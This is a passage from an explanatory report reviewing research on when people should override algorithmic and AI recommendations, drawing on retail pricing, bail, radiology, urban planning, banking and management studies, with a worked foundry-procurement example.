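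*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that merchants at a car parts retailer significantly reduced profits when they overrode a data-driven tool for stocking products. The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining products. This makes sense if the tool learns mainly from past sales, which are a poor guide to demand for a part whose market is only beginning to develop. A merchant may have heard which cars mechanics are starting to see.

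George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests dividing the work accordingly, with buyers choosing which products to carry and the algorithm deciding how to distribute the stock. This would use what buyers know about a product's prospects and give them more time for suppliers. At the pump company, the director might decide which foundries are acceptable and let the AI divide routine orders among them.

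The German fashion retailer Zalando has blocked overrides at random. Its algorithms set discounts in each country, but managers who follow a particular category, such as men's outdoor clothing, can lower the price further. These overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments on these overrides.

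The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. Zalando took the half of proposed overrides that it forecast would do worst and blocked a random sample of them without telling the managers who had proposed them. Blocking them raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but increased profit by 237%. That percentage is probably so large because profit was small to begin with; half of these products lost money with the overrides in place. One likely reason for the gain is that managers set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can charge more where demand is stronger.

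The other experiment also included the promising overrides, and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. Where managers had wanted to override the algorithm, blocking the overrides cut revenue by 38% and had no clear effect on profit overall. Blocking the better half of the overrides, as ranked by the forecasts, reduced profit, while blocking the worse half appeared to increase it, although this time the increase could have been due to chance.

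Two weeks may be too short to judge a fashion discount. Managers often lower prices because they expect to be left with unsold clothes, and the benefit of clearing them might appear only at the end of the season. The managers' pricing decisions could therefore look better in a longer experiment, particularly for products where they accepted a smaller profit to sell more.

Most managers at Zara, another fashion retailer, were more likely to override a pricing tool's recommendations when they had too many to check, according to IESE, a Spanish business school. Many of the overrides seem to have had little to do with knowledge of clothes. Clearer feedback on the revenue they had earned made managers follow the tool more, especially those who had overridden it the most. Giving an overworked manager the right to override every recommendation may therefore increase the number of overrides without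 improving them.

### When overriding adds value

These studies support overriding an algorithm in three fairly specific circumstances. The first is when the decision-maker has information that the system lacks and that predicts the outcome, as the better judges seem to have had. The second is when conditions have changed since the system's data were collected, or are changing too fast for it to keep up, as with growing products and fashion trends. The third is when the organisation has a goal that nobody gave the system. The inspectors mentioned such goals, but their choices did little to advance them.

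*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

Zalando's results suggest that an algorithm could help managers choose better cases to override by screening their overrides. Comparing the profit margin the algorithm forecast at the manager's price with the margin it forecast at its own price helped to separate good overrides from bad ones. But the forecast can't reflect facts the algorithm doesn't have. If the director rejects Foundry A because its metallurgist is leaving, the system will still forecast that A will do well and will rank her override among the worst. Under a strict screen, she could overrule the AI only when it forecast a small loss from doing so, which would leave her little real authority. It would be better to send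 doubtful overrides to a colleague, who can ask her what she knows.

Overrides also protect a company from rare disasters that most studies are too short to catch. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention an automated system that priced a textbook at $23 million, and another error that put thousands of products on sale for a penny and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Suppose managers' overrides cost a company €20,000 a year in slightly worse decisions but prevent one €500,000 mistake every ten years. They save €30,000 a year on balance, yet a one-year study would probably conclude that they lose money. (For prices, a minimum and a maximum would catch most such errors without anyone having to check every product.)

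A manager can rarely tell from her own record whether her overrides are any good. Even if the director could mark 20 of hers and found that 13 were right, someone with a 50% chance of being right each time would do at least that well about 13% of the time. For small repeat orders that either foundry could fill, the company could toss a coin to decide whose choice to follow whenever she and the AI disagreed. If they disagreed in 34 cases out of 100, as in the earlier calculation, the company would follow each of them about 17 times. That would be enough to reveal a large difference between them but not a small one, and no company would settle a three-year contract this way. The company might learn more by pooling the records of several managers and comparing types of override, such as those based on a recent visit.

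Overrides are harder to identify when the system is a chatbot. The systems in these studies gave each case a fixed score, rank or price, which researchers could compare with what the person did. A chatbot's recommendation may depend on how the manager words the question, and she can keep asking until she gets an answer she likes. Her final choice will then look like agreement. To count overrides, a company would have to record the manager's own choice before she consults the chatbot, then save the chatbot's first answer.

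### Judging people by the algorithm's goal

Most of these studies score people on the outcome that the algorithm was built to predict or improve, which gives the algorithm an advantage. A judge who also considers other things will do worse on a measure that counts only misconduct. The measure may also be flawed, since an arrest is not proof of a crime and a restaurant's past violations depend partly on how strict its inspectors were. An algorithm that always sends inspectors to the restaurants with the worst records could also make the others careless once they learn that nobody is coming.

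Angelova and colleagues had good reason to judge bail decisions by misconduct alone, because the law told these judges to consider only that risk. In case the judges cared more about some kinds of misconduct than others, they also repeated the analysis with other measures. When they weighted offences by their cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they divided defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so the others were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

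Few managers have such a clear goal. Angelova and colleagues note that their method is harder to apply to sentencing and college admissions, where decision-makers may legitimately have several aims. Choosing a foundry is more like those decisions. If the director pays extra to support the loyal local foundry, a comparison based on price and delivery will count that choice as a mistake.

However, the company can check whether her overrides serve the purpose she gives for them, as Kim and colleagues did with the inspectors' concern about distance. If she says she overrides the ranking to support local suppliers, but seven of her last ten overrides gave the contract to a foundry abroad, she needs a different explanation.

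## Workplace observation of how experts keep or lose authority

A log records when an inspector overrides an algorithm's recommendation, but not whether she checked it against the file first or dismissed it at a glance. Researchers have to watch people work to find out, and several teams have done so for months or even years.

Researchers who observe workplaces also see situations that most experiments leave out, such as having to explain an AI's decision to a customer or face the same sceptical boss every week. They can follow habits that change too slowly for an hour-long experiment to capture.

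A research team can observe only a few workplaces, so a difference between them may be due to luck. Suppose half of all planning offices lose influence over a few years, whatever they do with AI. If researchers compare one office that shows the public detailed AI forecasts with one that doesn't, there is a 25% chance that only the first will lose influence. Detailed field notes can make luck a less plausible explanation by showing how the office lost influence, but they can't show how often the same thing happens elsewhere.

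Observers who listen to experts explain their decisions can also miss an AI's influence and credit the experts with independent judgment. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a randomised trial in which 50 data analysts worked with an AI agent. For each of several judgment calls, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts went along with the agent in 86% of their analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

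### Radiologists who checked an opaque tool

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports on ten months of fieldwork in a large American teaching hospital. The researchers spent over 500 hours with radiologists in three departments and documented more than 1,000 cases. The radiologists used AI to look for lung and breast cancer and to estimate the maturity of children's bones. They formed their own judgment before looking at the AI's result, and they could overrule it. In all three departments, the AI's result differed from theirs in most of the cases the researchers watched. The results came without reasons, so these differences at first made the radiologists less certain.

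The lung tool drew a circle around each suspicious spot on a CT scan, which shows the chest in thin slices. The radiologists zoomed in on the circle, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked at the patient's earlier scans. One of them was puzzled by three circles in places he hadn't flagged. After examining each, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call such ways of relating an expert's knowledge to an AI's output "AI interrogation practices". The lung radiologists ended up more confident in their diagnoses, even when they overruled the tool.

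The other two departments did little of this. The breast radiologists each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case. After years of seeing the tool mark harmless tissue, they usually glanced at its marks and dismissed them. The bone specialists compared an x-ray of a child's hand with textbook images, one for each year of age, whereas their AI gave answers in years and months, such as "11 years 8 months". In one case, a radiologist estimated a bone age between 8 and 9, and the AI's estimate was close to 10. She reviewed the same images, found nothing new and kept her answer.

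The tools don't explain the difference, since all three had good published results and none came with explanations for its output. Openness to AI doesn't explain it either, because all three departments were open to using it. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists are more likely to probe an AI's results if they expect this to reduce their uncertainty, have the time, and have images with enough detail to search. A CT scan gives them far more to search than a single x-ray.

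The lung radiologists never learned how the tool chose a spot, but they could look at the spot and see whether anything was there. A bone-age estimate such as "11 years 8 months" doesn't direct a radiologist to any particular part of the x-ray. Researchers could highlight the parts that mattered most to the bone-age algorithm, but the hospital's version lacked this feature. A procurement director could likewise probe an opaque ranking if it came with claims she could check without knowing how the model works, such as "Foundry A's deliveries have slowed since March".

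Lebovitz and colleagues had no long-term data on the patients' health, so they could not tell whether the lung radiologists made better diagnoses as a result. Ignoring a tool that raises many false alarms may be sensible for someone with three minutes per patient. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports a separate experiment in which giving radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average.

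Deciding before seeing the AI's advice, a safeguard that researchers have tested in experiments, also had a limit at the hospital. Radiologists in all three departments worked this way, but in two departments they stayed so independent that the AI contributed very little.

### Planners who presented forecasts as fact

Unlike radiologists, who make diagnoses themselves, urban planners have to win the support of officials and residents. Leonardi and Leavell (2026), in *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous*, compared two planning organisations in the western United States, which they call Ocean and Mountain. Their evidence includes 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation. Both organisations used UrbanSim, a simulation tool that predicts how a policy would change a region over 20 years, including where people will live, how much they will travel and what land will cost. It makes these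 predictions for individual plots of land.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) reports that Ocean's planners emphasised how sophisticated their model was, showed people 3D graphics and spoke of what "will happen". Their audiences became emotionally immersed in the scenes and began to treat them as the future. Because they thought they could already see the future, they didn't need a planner to interpret it, and the planners found that their audiences no longer cared what they had to add.

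Leonardi and Leavell call this illusion "artificial certainty": complex future outcomes seem definitively knowable even though they are inherently uncertain. They call Ocean's strategy "enhancement", because it amplified what the technology appeared able to do. Mountain's planners used "modulation", which means toning down or qualifying what the output seems to claim, and they kept their authority. Three practices separated the two organisations:

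- Controlling the level of detail: Ocean showed as much as possible. Mountain showed enough for a useful discussion, often in ordinary charts.
- Shaping stakeholder engagement: Ocean drew people into the simulated scenes. Mountain kept discussions of what people wanted for the region separate from the modelling, and limited the public's part in the modelling.
- Constructing the model's meaning: Ocean presented the output as what would happen. Mountain used the model alongside other tools and treated it as subordinate to the planners' judgment.

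Leonardi and Leavell also distinguish representations *of* the future from representations *for* the future. Roughly, Ocean's graphics were presented as showing the region in 20 years, while Mountain's charts helped people think about what to do.

A more detailed forecast can look more reliable while being less so. Suppose a region has 1,000 empty plots, and each independently has a 10% chance of getting a new building. The region will get about 100 new buildings, very probably between 80 and 120. A 3D picture of one simulated future will also show about 100, but only about 10 of them will be on plots that actually get one. Planners can therefore defend the total but not the locations. The audience couldn't tell this from the picture, because UrbanSim gave highly speculative scenarios the same polish as more dependable predictions. UrbanSim's documentation states that models simplify reality,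 but few people at a public meeting will have read it.

Experiments support part of this account. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people almost stopped admitting ignorance, both when they asked for the AI's answer and when the researchers showed it unprompted. But the questions had known answers, and no expert was there to interpret the AI's advice.

People are sometimes meant to treat a model as real. *How the map becomes the territory* (Leonardi and Leavell, 2024) discusses digital twins, which are models linked to a real object, such as a jet engine, so that a change in one changes the other. A twin is of little use to people who don't believe in it. Models of human behaviour are harder to keep matched to reality, partly because people may rightly refuse to do what the model predicts if they know something its designers didn't.

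Forecasts about people can also help cause what they predict. Leonardi and Leavell describe a formula for pricing stock options that was inaccurate when it appeared in 1973, but prices came to match it after traders adopted it. Similarly, a forecast that one district will grow might persuade officials to build a road there, which brings the growth. Planners who present such a forecast as fact hide the fact that the public could still choose differently.

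### Whether restraint served the public

Mountain's planners kept their authority partly by showing people less and limiting their involvement, which may have protected the planners more than the public. A resident who can't see the forecast for her own street can't point out that it puts houses on land that floods every winter. UrbanSim's *Smarter Urban Development with AI* promises analysis accessible to everyone, with "no PhD, programming, or GIS skills required" (GIS is mapping software). This is marketing, but it appeals to a reasonable wish to see the evidence without an expert's permission. Policymakers may also not get the information they need. One Mountain modeller said they would "skim it and trash it" if they got too many details, and added, "I give them what they want."

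Leonardi and Leavell answer that expert authority also protects the public. They argue that authoritative-looking pictures can convince laypeople that they fully understand something complicated, and that experts have traditionally guarded against this by interpreting the pictures. On this view, Mountain's planners kept people aware of the uncertainty so that they could make informed decisions. The example of the 1,000 plots partly supports this, since most of the detail in the picture would have misled people. But the evidence is about how people regarded the forecasts and the planners. It doesn't show that Mountain's residents got better plans or would have chosen to see less.

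UrbanSim's *Case Study* of a planning agency in southeast Michigan reports that members accepted forecasts more readily once the forecasts covered individual plots, and that they adopted the latest one unanimously. The company has an interest in reporting this. Even if the account is accurate, members may have agreed because the forecasts had improved or because the forecasts now looked too convincing to question.

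Planners can show detail without presenting it as fact. They could show three simulated futures for the same street, or colour each plot by its chance of getting a building. The resident could then object to the houses on the flood-prone land without thinking they are certain to be built there. Leaving out detail also risks losing the caveat that matters, as Hill describes.

### Experts who could not overrule the AI

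Some experts lose the decision altogether but still have to explain it, unlike the radiologists, who could reject the AI's answer, and the planners, who could decide how to present it. *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) compares loan consultants at a large German bank, seed sorters at a plant-breeding company and recruiters at a global consumer goods firm. Management at each company had introduced an AI system to make decisions that used to belong to these experts, who could not easily overrule it and often could not follow its reasoning.

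Mayer and colleagues use the term "explaining practices" for the ways the experts got clients to understand and accept these decisions. Two conditions shaped these practices: whether clients thought the experts knew something the clients did not, and whether the two sides met often enough for the experts to learn what clients needed.

| | Loan consultants | Seed sorters | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|---|
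| Clients | Bank customers | Supply chain managers | Senior managers |
| Did clients see their expertise as unique? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did they meet regularly? | No | Yes | Yes |
| First response | Hid the AI's output | Hid the AI's output | Displayed the AI's output |
| Later response | Went on hiding it | Added their own knowledge | Redesigned the output |
| Authority over clients | Weakened | Strengthened | Strengthened, at least for a time |

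The loan consultants feared that customers would stop valuing them if they knew that the AI made the decisions. When the AI rejected an application, it produced a page of reasons, but these often made no sense to the consultants. They kept the screen turned away from customers and gave their own reasons, a practice that Mayer and colleagues call "masking". For example, a consultant might blame a new income threshold. One told a surprised customer that he must have a bad entry in his credit history.

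Customers seldom argued because they assumed the consultant knew best, but some planned to try another bank. Most applied for a loan only once or a few times over several years, so the consultants never found out how unconvincing they had been. By 2025, management was worried that customers would see no point in a bank with branches. Masking can also harm customers directly. Someone whose real problem is an irregular income may spend a year trying to repair their credit history instead.

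The seed sorters began in the same way. They used to judge seeds by sight and touch, but now a machine scanned each batch and sorted it immediately, leaving them no chance to intervene. When managers asked why the machine had rejected so many seeds, the sorters blamed colour or size, even if the model had used something else. But the managers had to decide which country to send each batch to, and complained that "colour" didn't help.

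The sorters therefore studied the machine's images and learned to link certain patterns to seeds that come up late or unevenly. They started showing managers the images in weekly meetings and ran small research projects comparing the patterns with how the seeds grew. Managers came to rely more on the sorters. Mayer and colleagues call this "enhancing". Despite the similar name, it is almost the opposite of Ocean's enhancement, because the sorters added their own knowledge to the AI's output instead of amplifying what the output seemed to prove.

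The recruiters had little authority to lose, because senior managers thought they were better judges of who would succeed in the business. The recruiters therefore welcomed an AI that scored candidates' personalities, and showed its scores and graphs to the managers ("showcasing"). As the theory of competing epistemic regimes would predict, the managers gave weight to the figures that they had not given to the recruiters' opinions. The managers were impressed until they tried to use the scores, and one asked whether 59 was good or bad.

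The recruiters then spent four months working with the AI's developers on a new report, which compared each candidate with high- and low-performing employees and suggested interview questions. This work was "calibrating", or adjusting the output so that it seemed to need no expert to explain it. One manager was unsure about a candidate's motivation but argued for hiring her, partly because her AI score was the highest.

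That made the recruiters more influential, but not necessarily more accurate. The company judged them partly by how many of their candidates passed the managers' interviews. If managers pass candidates because of a high AI score, the pass rate will rise even if the score doesn't predict who will do the job well.

### Authority over clients without authority over the decision

The seed sorters show that experts can keep, and even gain, authority over clients without controlling the decision. They could not save seeds that the machine rejected, yet managers sought their advice more than before. They regained their authority as a source, and some say over what counted as good grounds. Their projects tested the images against results in the field, and they were responsible for validating the models when buyers complained.

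The recruiters' authority was harder to see. They chose which employees the report would use for comparison, and that choice could make the same candidate look strong or weak. This gave them some authority over the outcome, as setting the weights in a supplier ranking would, but the managers credited the AI. Mayer and colleagues suspect that this will eventually weaken the recruiters' position, though their fieldwork ended too early to tell.

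Regular contact may not be the only reason these two groups did better than the loan consultants. The groups' clients also still had decisions to make. A supply chain manager had to choose a destination for the seeds, and a senior manager had to choose whom to hire, so both could use a good explanation immediately. The loan customers had already received a final answer. If this difference is what mattered, giving the consultants more time with customers would help only if the consultants could also tell customers something useful, such as what would get their next application approved.

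A comparison of three companies cannot separate these explanations, because the companies also differed in their industries, their AI systems and whether the clients were colleagues or customers. No group combined doubted expertise with rare contact, the combination in which authority should be weakest if Mayer and colleagues are right. A different researcher observed each company, so some of the contrast may come from what each observer noticed.

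Clients' acceptance is also poor evidence that a decision was right. Supply chain managers sometimes used the sorters' explanations to reject buyers' complaints and refuse refunds. If the AI had misjudged those seeds, a persuasive sorter would have made the mistake harder to correct. The pump company could have the same problem if the AI chose the foundry and the director only explained the choice. She might convince everyone that foundry A was best, but she would need a way to stop the contract if she heard that its metallurgist was leaving.

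The AI in all three companies made predictions, and Mayer and colleagues expect generative AI to change the experts' role again. It could help experts adapt explanations to each client, or let clients get explanations without an expert. For example, a supply chain manager might ask a chatbot what a pattern in the images means. He would then have less reason to phone the sorter, unless she also knew how last year's seeds with that pattern had grown.

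## What managers say they do: interviews, surveys and the Human–AI Autonomy Loop

Interviews and surveys can reach many more managers than workplace observation can. In *Dancing with the algorithm*, Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis asked 122 senior professionals at large Italian firms how they keep their autonomy when AI helps them decide. The respondents used forecasting models, recommenders, generative assistants and tools that turn documents, speech or images into data. The researchers excluded systems that run without human oversight.

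The Human–AI Autonomy Loop, a framework based on the managers' answers, divides a decision into four phases. In this framework, a manager's autonomy can vary from phase to phase. For example, she may exercise it fully when she chooses a supplier but hardly at all when she draws up the list of candidates.

### From data to wisdom

The loop uses an old scheme from the study of knowledge management, usually called DIKW after its four layers of data, information, knowledge and wisdom. Data are raw records, such as the arrival date of each batch of castings from Foundry A. They become information when someone organises them for comparison, for example by working out that A was late with 8% of its orders and B with 3%. Knowledge connects such figures with reasons for acting. The director might know that all of A's late orders came from one furnace, which A has since replaced. Wisdom concerns purposes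 and consequences, such as whether the company should pay more to keep a loyal local foundry in business.

Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis pair data with framing the problem, information with evaluating the options, knowledge with committing to one of them, and wisdom with carrying out the decision and learning from it. They think AI is most useful for data and information, while knowledge and wisdom depend more on people. The stages form a loop because what a company learns from one decision determines which data it collects for the next.

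Some of these pairs are odd, because defining the problem can take more wisdom than any later step, and tracking a delivery takes mostly data. The paper presents the scheme as a way of looking at decisions, not a strict ladder, and a quarter of the statements analysed fell outside the four matching pairs.

### Threats and safeguards in the four phases

| Phase | What the AI does | Threat to autonomy | Main safeguard |
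|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | Collects and sorts data, flags what looks important | Managers take over the AI's version of the problem | People define the problem before they see any AI output |
| Evaluate | Ranks, compares and simulates options | Measurable factors crowd out the rest, and caveats drop out of sight | A log of why managers refused advice |
| Commit | Recommends an option | Managers borrow the AI's reasons, or have a choice in name only | Written reasons and purposes |
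| Enact | Carries out and monitors the decision | Automation spreads from routine tasks to important decisions | A map of decisions that nobody may hand to AI |

*Framing sovereignty* is the ability to decide what is relevant, and how much detail to consider, before the software's default settings determine it. To protect this, Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis recommend holding planning workshops without AI and having managers write down their objectives before they open a dashboard. Some of their respondents also restricted what the AI could see. "We don't feed it everything – we segment certain knowledge areas", one wrote. This can keep confidential or misleading data out, but an AI with less information may give worse advice.

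*Epistemic friction* means deliberately resisting, questioning and correcting AI output before anyone acts on it. Its practices include keeping "why-not logs", in which managers record why they rejected advice, and comparing the AI's suggestions with past cases and experts' opinions. Another proposal is for "shadow interpretation teams" to study the same output separately and look for bias or missing context. These practices take time, and experiments with similar safeguards have had mixed results.

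Another drawback of a why-not log is that, because it covers only refusals, it could push a company towards expecting managers to follow the AI's output and justify any departure from it. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers in healthcare, finance and management, found that organisations had this expectation in the management systems it studied, while clinicians regarded judging and overriding AI output as part of their normal work. The text box where the director explains only her departures from the ranking carries a similar risk.

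The safeguard for the commit phase avoids this problem because it applies to every decision, including those that follow the AI. The manager has to record a "why" (her reasoning about causes and effects) and a "what for" (the result she wants and whom it should benefit). This is partly meant to stop managers from protecting their reputations by letting the AI supply their reasons.

A manager with good reasons may still not feel free to act on them. *Legitimacy bandwidth* is an organisation's permission to choose an option that looks worse on the AI's measure, provided its purpose justifies the choice. Without this permission, managers may have only *symbolic autonomy*, which they hold in principle but can't use in practice. For example, a director may be entitled to reject the AI's ranking, yet anger the finance chief whenever her choice costs even slightly more. In Aghion and Tirole's terms,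 she has formal authority without real authority.

Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis also want managers to apply three tests to a recommendation before accepting it. Its goal should fit the organisation's stated values and the common good, it should respect people's dignity and keep foreseeable harm low, and long-term harm to society or the environment should not outweigh its short-term gains. If the recommendation fails, the manager should refuse it, redesign it or wait. The tests are a useful reminder of what a score leaves out, but two sensible managers could apply them to the same recommendation and reach opposite conclusions.

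*Governed delegation* covers the enact phase. AI carries out routine operations within set limits, while people control the goals and can reverse its actions. As one respondent put it, "AI takes the wheel sometimes, but only within a sandbox we control". The map of decisions that stay with people marks these limits, and some important actions may also need a person's signature.

### One override, followed through the loop

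Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis sketch how a fairness objection to one recommendation could change later ones. Suppose an AI system ranks ten employees for a team leader's job and puts one of them ninth, largely because she has no performance ratings for a year. She spent that year on parental leave. The selection panel overrides the system and interviews her. Her case then goes through four steps:

1. Capture: The log stores the ranking and the panel's choice. The panel adds a note that the missing year was parental leave and that counting it against her is unfair.
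2. Curate: At the end of the quarter, someone reads all the notes, finds four similar cases, and writes down the lesson that missing ratings during approved leave are not a sign of poor work.
3. Translate: The company adds a label, "approved leave", to its data. It marks the case as an example for retraining the model and makes a rule that the system may not lower anyone's rank because of such leave.
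4. Instrument: The personnel department changes its records so that every future gap comes with a reason.

The next panel therefore starts with data that distinguish leave from poor work, so an employee whose panel is less alert gets the same protection. This is the most valuable idea in the framework, because an ordinary override helps one person and nobody looks at it again.

However, the loop would spread a bad override as efficiently as a good one. Most of the bail judges described earlier did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A court that had turned all their reasons for overriding into labels and rules would probably have made the algorithm worse.

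A company can reduce this risk by separating the value judgments in an override from the predictions. "We will not count parental leave against anyone" is a value judgment, so someone with the authority to make it can turn it into a rule immediately. "People who have taken leave perform just as well afterwards" is a prediction, and the company should check it against results before retraining the model. Otherwise, the model may just learn to imitate the panel.

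### The foundry contract in four phases

The pump company could use the loop to choose its foundry. To frame the decision, the director meets the production manager and the salesperson who deals with the water utility before anyone opens the supplier database. They agree that the company will need 24,000 castings a year, or 16,000 if the utility leaves, and that two foundries on shorter contracts would be acceptable. They review the weights for price, delivery and financial health and leave them unchanged. They also decide that the local foundry that helped during the shortage will stay on the list whatever its credit rating.

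In the evaluate phase, the AI again ranks Foundry A just ahead of Foundry B. The director notes in the log that A's chief metallurgist is reportedly leaving, and that a slightly higher weight for delivery would put B first. A colleague who hasn't seen her notes reviews the same ranking and points out that A's price advantage depends on the utility's renewal. The director then phones Foundry A, which confirms that the metallurgist is leaving in May.

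When she commits, B will cost €1.32 million a year at 24,000 castings, which is €60,000, or just under 5%, more than A. The company lets her spend up to 5% more than the recommended option if she gives a reason someone can check, so B is within her legitimacy bandwidth. Under "why", she writes that A is losing the person who controls the quality of its castings, and that A is cheaper only if the utility stays. Under "what for", she writes that the company needs sound housings next year whether or not its sales fall.

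To enact the decision, an AI agent orders up to 2,500 castings a month from B. It may not change foundries, accept a price rise or relax the quality standard, because the map reserves those decisions for people. A year later, the director compares B's deliveries with her reasons for the decision. If she hears from A's other customers that its castings did get worse, the company can add "key staff leaving" to the database for every foundry, so that the next search starts with that information.

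All this might take three days longer than approving the first name on a page. That seems reasonable for a three-year contract worth nearly €4 million, but not for an order of paint. The 5% limit also means that real authority can lie with whoever set it. If B had cost 8% more, the director would have had to accept A or ask for permission, however good her reasons were.

### How much the interviews can show

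Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis conducted their interviews in writing. They emailed ten open questions to 1,256 top managers in three rounds, and 122 of them, about one in ten, returned usable replies. When people fill in a form alone, a researcher has little chance to ask when something last happened or to see a log that a manager mentions.

According to the paper, statistical comparisons and follow-up calls ruled out nonresponse bias. But none of the respondents was a beginner with AI, and 107 of the 122 had advanced experience. Managers who have thought hard about controlling AI are probably also the most willing to write about it. Almost any manager would like to believe that AI advises and managers decide, so questions about autonomy may have encouraged respondents to present themselves as in charge.

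The study can't show that decisions naturally fall into these four phases, because the authors started with them. They linked each question to particular phases and layers, then assigned every statement one phase and one layer. The rules for assigning phases and layers overlapped. A dashboard or scorecard was a sign of both evaluation and information, and a decision memo was a sign of both commitment and knowledge. This overlap explains some of the match between phases and layers, where 75% of the statements about evaluation concern information and 72% of those about commitment concern knowledge. The paper also uses one remark, about auditing what the AI does, as an example of both data in the preparation phase and wisdom in the implementation phase.

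Two people coded 30 of the interviews separately and agreed 88% of the time once they had clarified their definitions, so other researchers could probably apply the codes in much the same way. The agreement rate doesn't measure how accurately the managers described their own behaviour.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It reports 67 codes and 23 themes in one place, 69 codes and 17 themes in another, and 18 themes in its account of the focus groups. It gives a total of 1,262 statements, but also says that 119 statements were 7.94% of the total, which implies about 1,500. The four themes in the commit phase add up to 502 statements, but a table in the appendix lists 304 for that phase. Some statements may have been counted under more than one theme, which would be harmless, but the paper doesn't explain this. These discrepancies don't undermine the ideas in the framework, but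 they make the figures for how common each theme was less dependable. Those figures also count statements, not managers, so one talkative respondent could supply several.

More seriously, the study did not measure the results of any decisions, so it does not show whether managers who keep why-not logs choose better suppliers, or override AI at better moments, than those who don't. Two focus groups, one of five academics and one of five senior managers, supported the framework, which suggests that it makes sense to people who know the subject. Some of the safeguards, including the workshops without AI and the shadow teams, are the paper's recommendations, so even the managers' accounts are not evidence for them.

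Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis acknowledge several of these problems. They note that their respondents were recalling past decisions and that managers at large Italian firms may differ from managers elsewhere. They did not study the people who design AI systems, and they gave little attention to power, emotion and professional identity. They also warn that real decisions are less orderly than the four-phase model, because phases overlap and managers return to earlier ones.

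### Who credits AI with authority

*Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* examined which attitudes lead people to accept AI's judgment. Respondents rated statements such as "I can rely on the system", then answered questions about imagined situations, including a criminal trial, a job interview and a mortgage application. Those who trusted automation more were also more willing to accept AI's judgment, but the link was weak. The strongest correlation, between trust and the view that AI should replace people, was 0.26, so trust accounts for about 7% of the variation in those answers. People with more respect for traditional authority were slightly less willing to have an AI judge them in a criminal trial.

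The survey paper concludes that differences this small would be unlikely to change what people do. The survey is also weak evidence about managers in 2026, because more than 60% of respondents were under 26, it began among computer science students, and it ended in January 2024.

One of its questions, still worth asking in any company, was about an AI system that is consistently more accurate than the average expert at a risky task. Respondents could say that people should always be free to disagree with it, that people should disagree only with solid evidence that it is wrong, that it should replace them, or that no AI could ever be so accurate. The article doesn't report how many chose each answer. Requiring solid evidence would still leave the final decision to a person, but under that rule the director could not have acted on what she heard at a trade fair about the metallurgist until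 Foundry A confirmed it.

### Confidence and critical thinking

People's confidence in AI for a particular task may matter more than their trust in AI generally. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 uses and reported thinking critically in 555 of them (59%). For each use, they rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in the AI, in their own ability to do the task, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

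Each additional point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. For someone with a 60% chance of reporting it, one more point of confidence in the AI would correspond to a chance of about 43%. The chance would be about 66% with one more point of confidence in their own ability, and about 67% with one more point of confidence in evaluating the output. General trust in generative AI made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for these ratings.

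This doesn't prove that confidence in AI makes people careless, and Lee and colleagues don't claim it does. Careful people may have less confidence in AI because they have found mistakes in its work. Checking less can also be sensible. A director who has checked a hundred AI summaries of delivery records and found no errors has good reason to be confident and to spend her time on something else.

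Self-reports are a particular problem here because people find it hard to observe their own thinking. Some participants confused finding a task easier with thinking less critically about it, especially when they were happy with the AI's answer. The 319 participants were also mostly young (72% were under 35), and only 35 worked in business and financial operations.

Their explanations may be more useful to a company than the correlations. As reasons for not thinking critically, 83 people mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 thought the task was trivial, and 44 lacked time. One sales representative risked losing his job if he missed a daily quota, so he had little time to consider the output, and a course in critical thinking would not solve that. Another 58 said they found it hard to inspect the AI's answers, often because they didn't know enough about the subject. Eleven thought checking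 was not part of their job, which is one way several people can miss a caveat like the one about the water utility.

The participants also said they put less effort into finding information and producing drafts, and more into verifying, adapting and supervising what the AI produces. Managers already needed to be able to judge other people's work, and this change makes that ability more important.

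### What executives say about disagreeing with AI

Surveys of executives differ widely on what happens when AI disagrees with them. In the Capgemini Research Institute survey, only 1% said they follow the AI, while 39% share their reasoning with it and try to reach a better decision together, and 17% have it rerun the analysis. But Fortune (2025) reports a survey by the software company SAP in which about 74% of executives had more confidence in AI for business advice than in colleagues or friends. In the same survey, according to eWeek's *Trust AI or Peers More for Advice?*, 44% would trust generative AI to override a decision they had planned. Solis, in *AI Is Changing More Than Work, It’s Rewiring Executive Decision-Making*, cites a survey of 200 British business leaders for Confluent, another software company, in which 70% said they second-guess themselves when AI disagrees.

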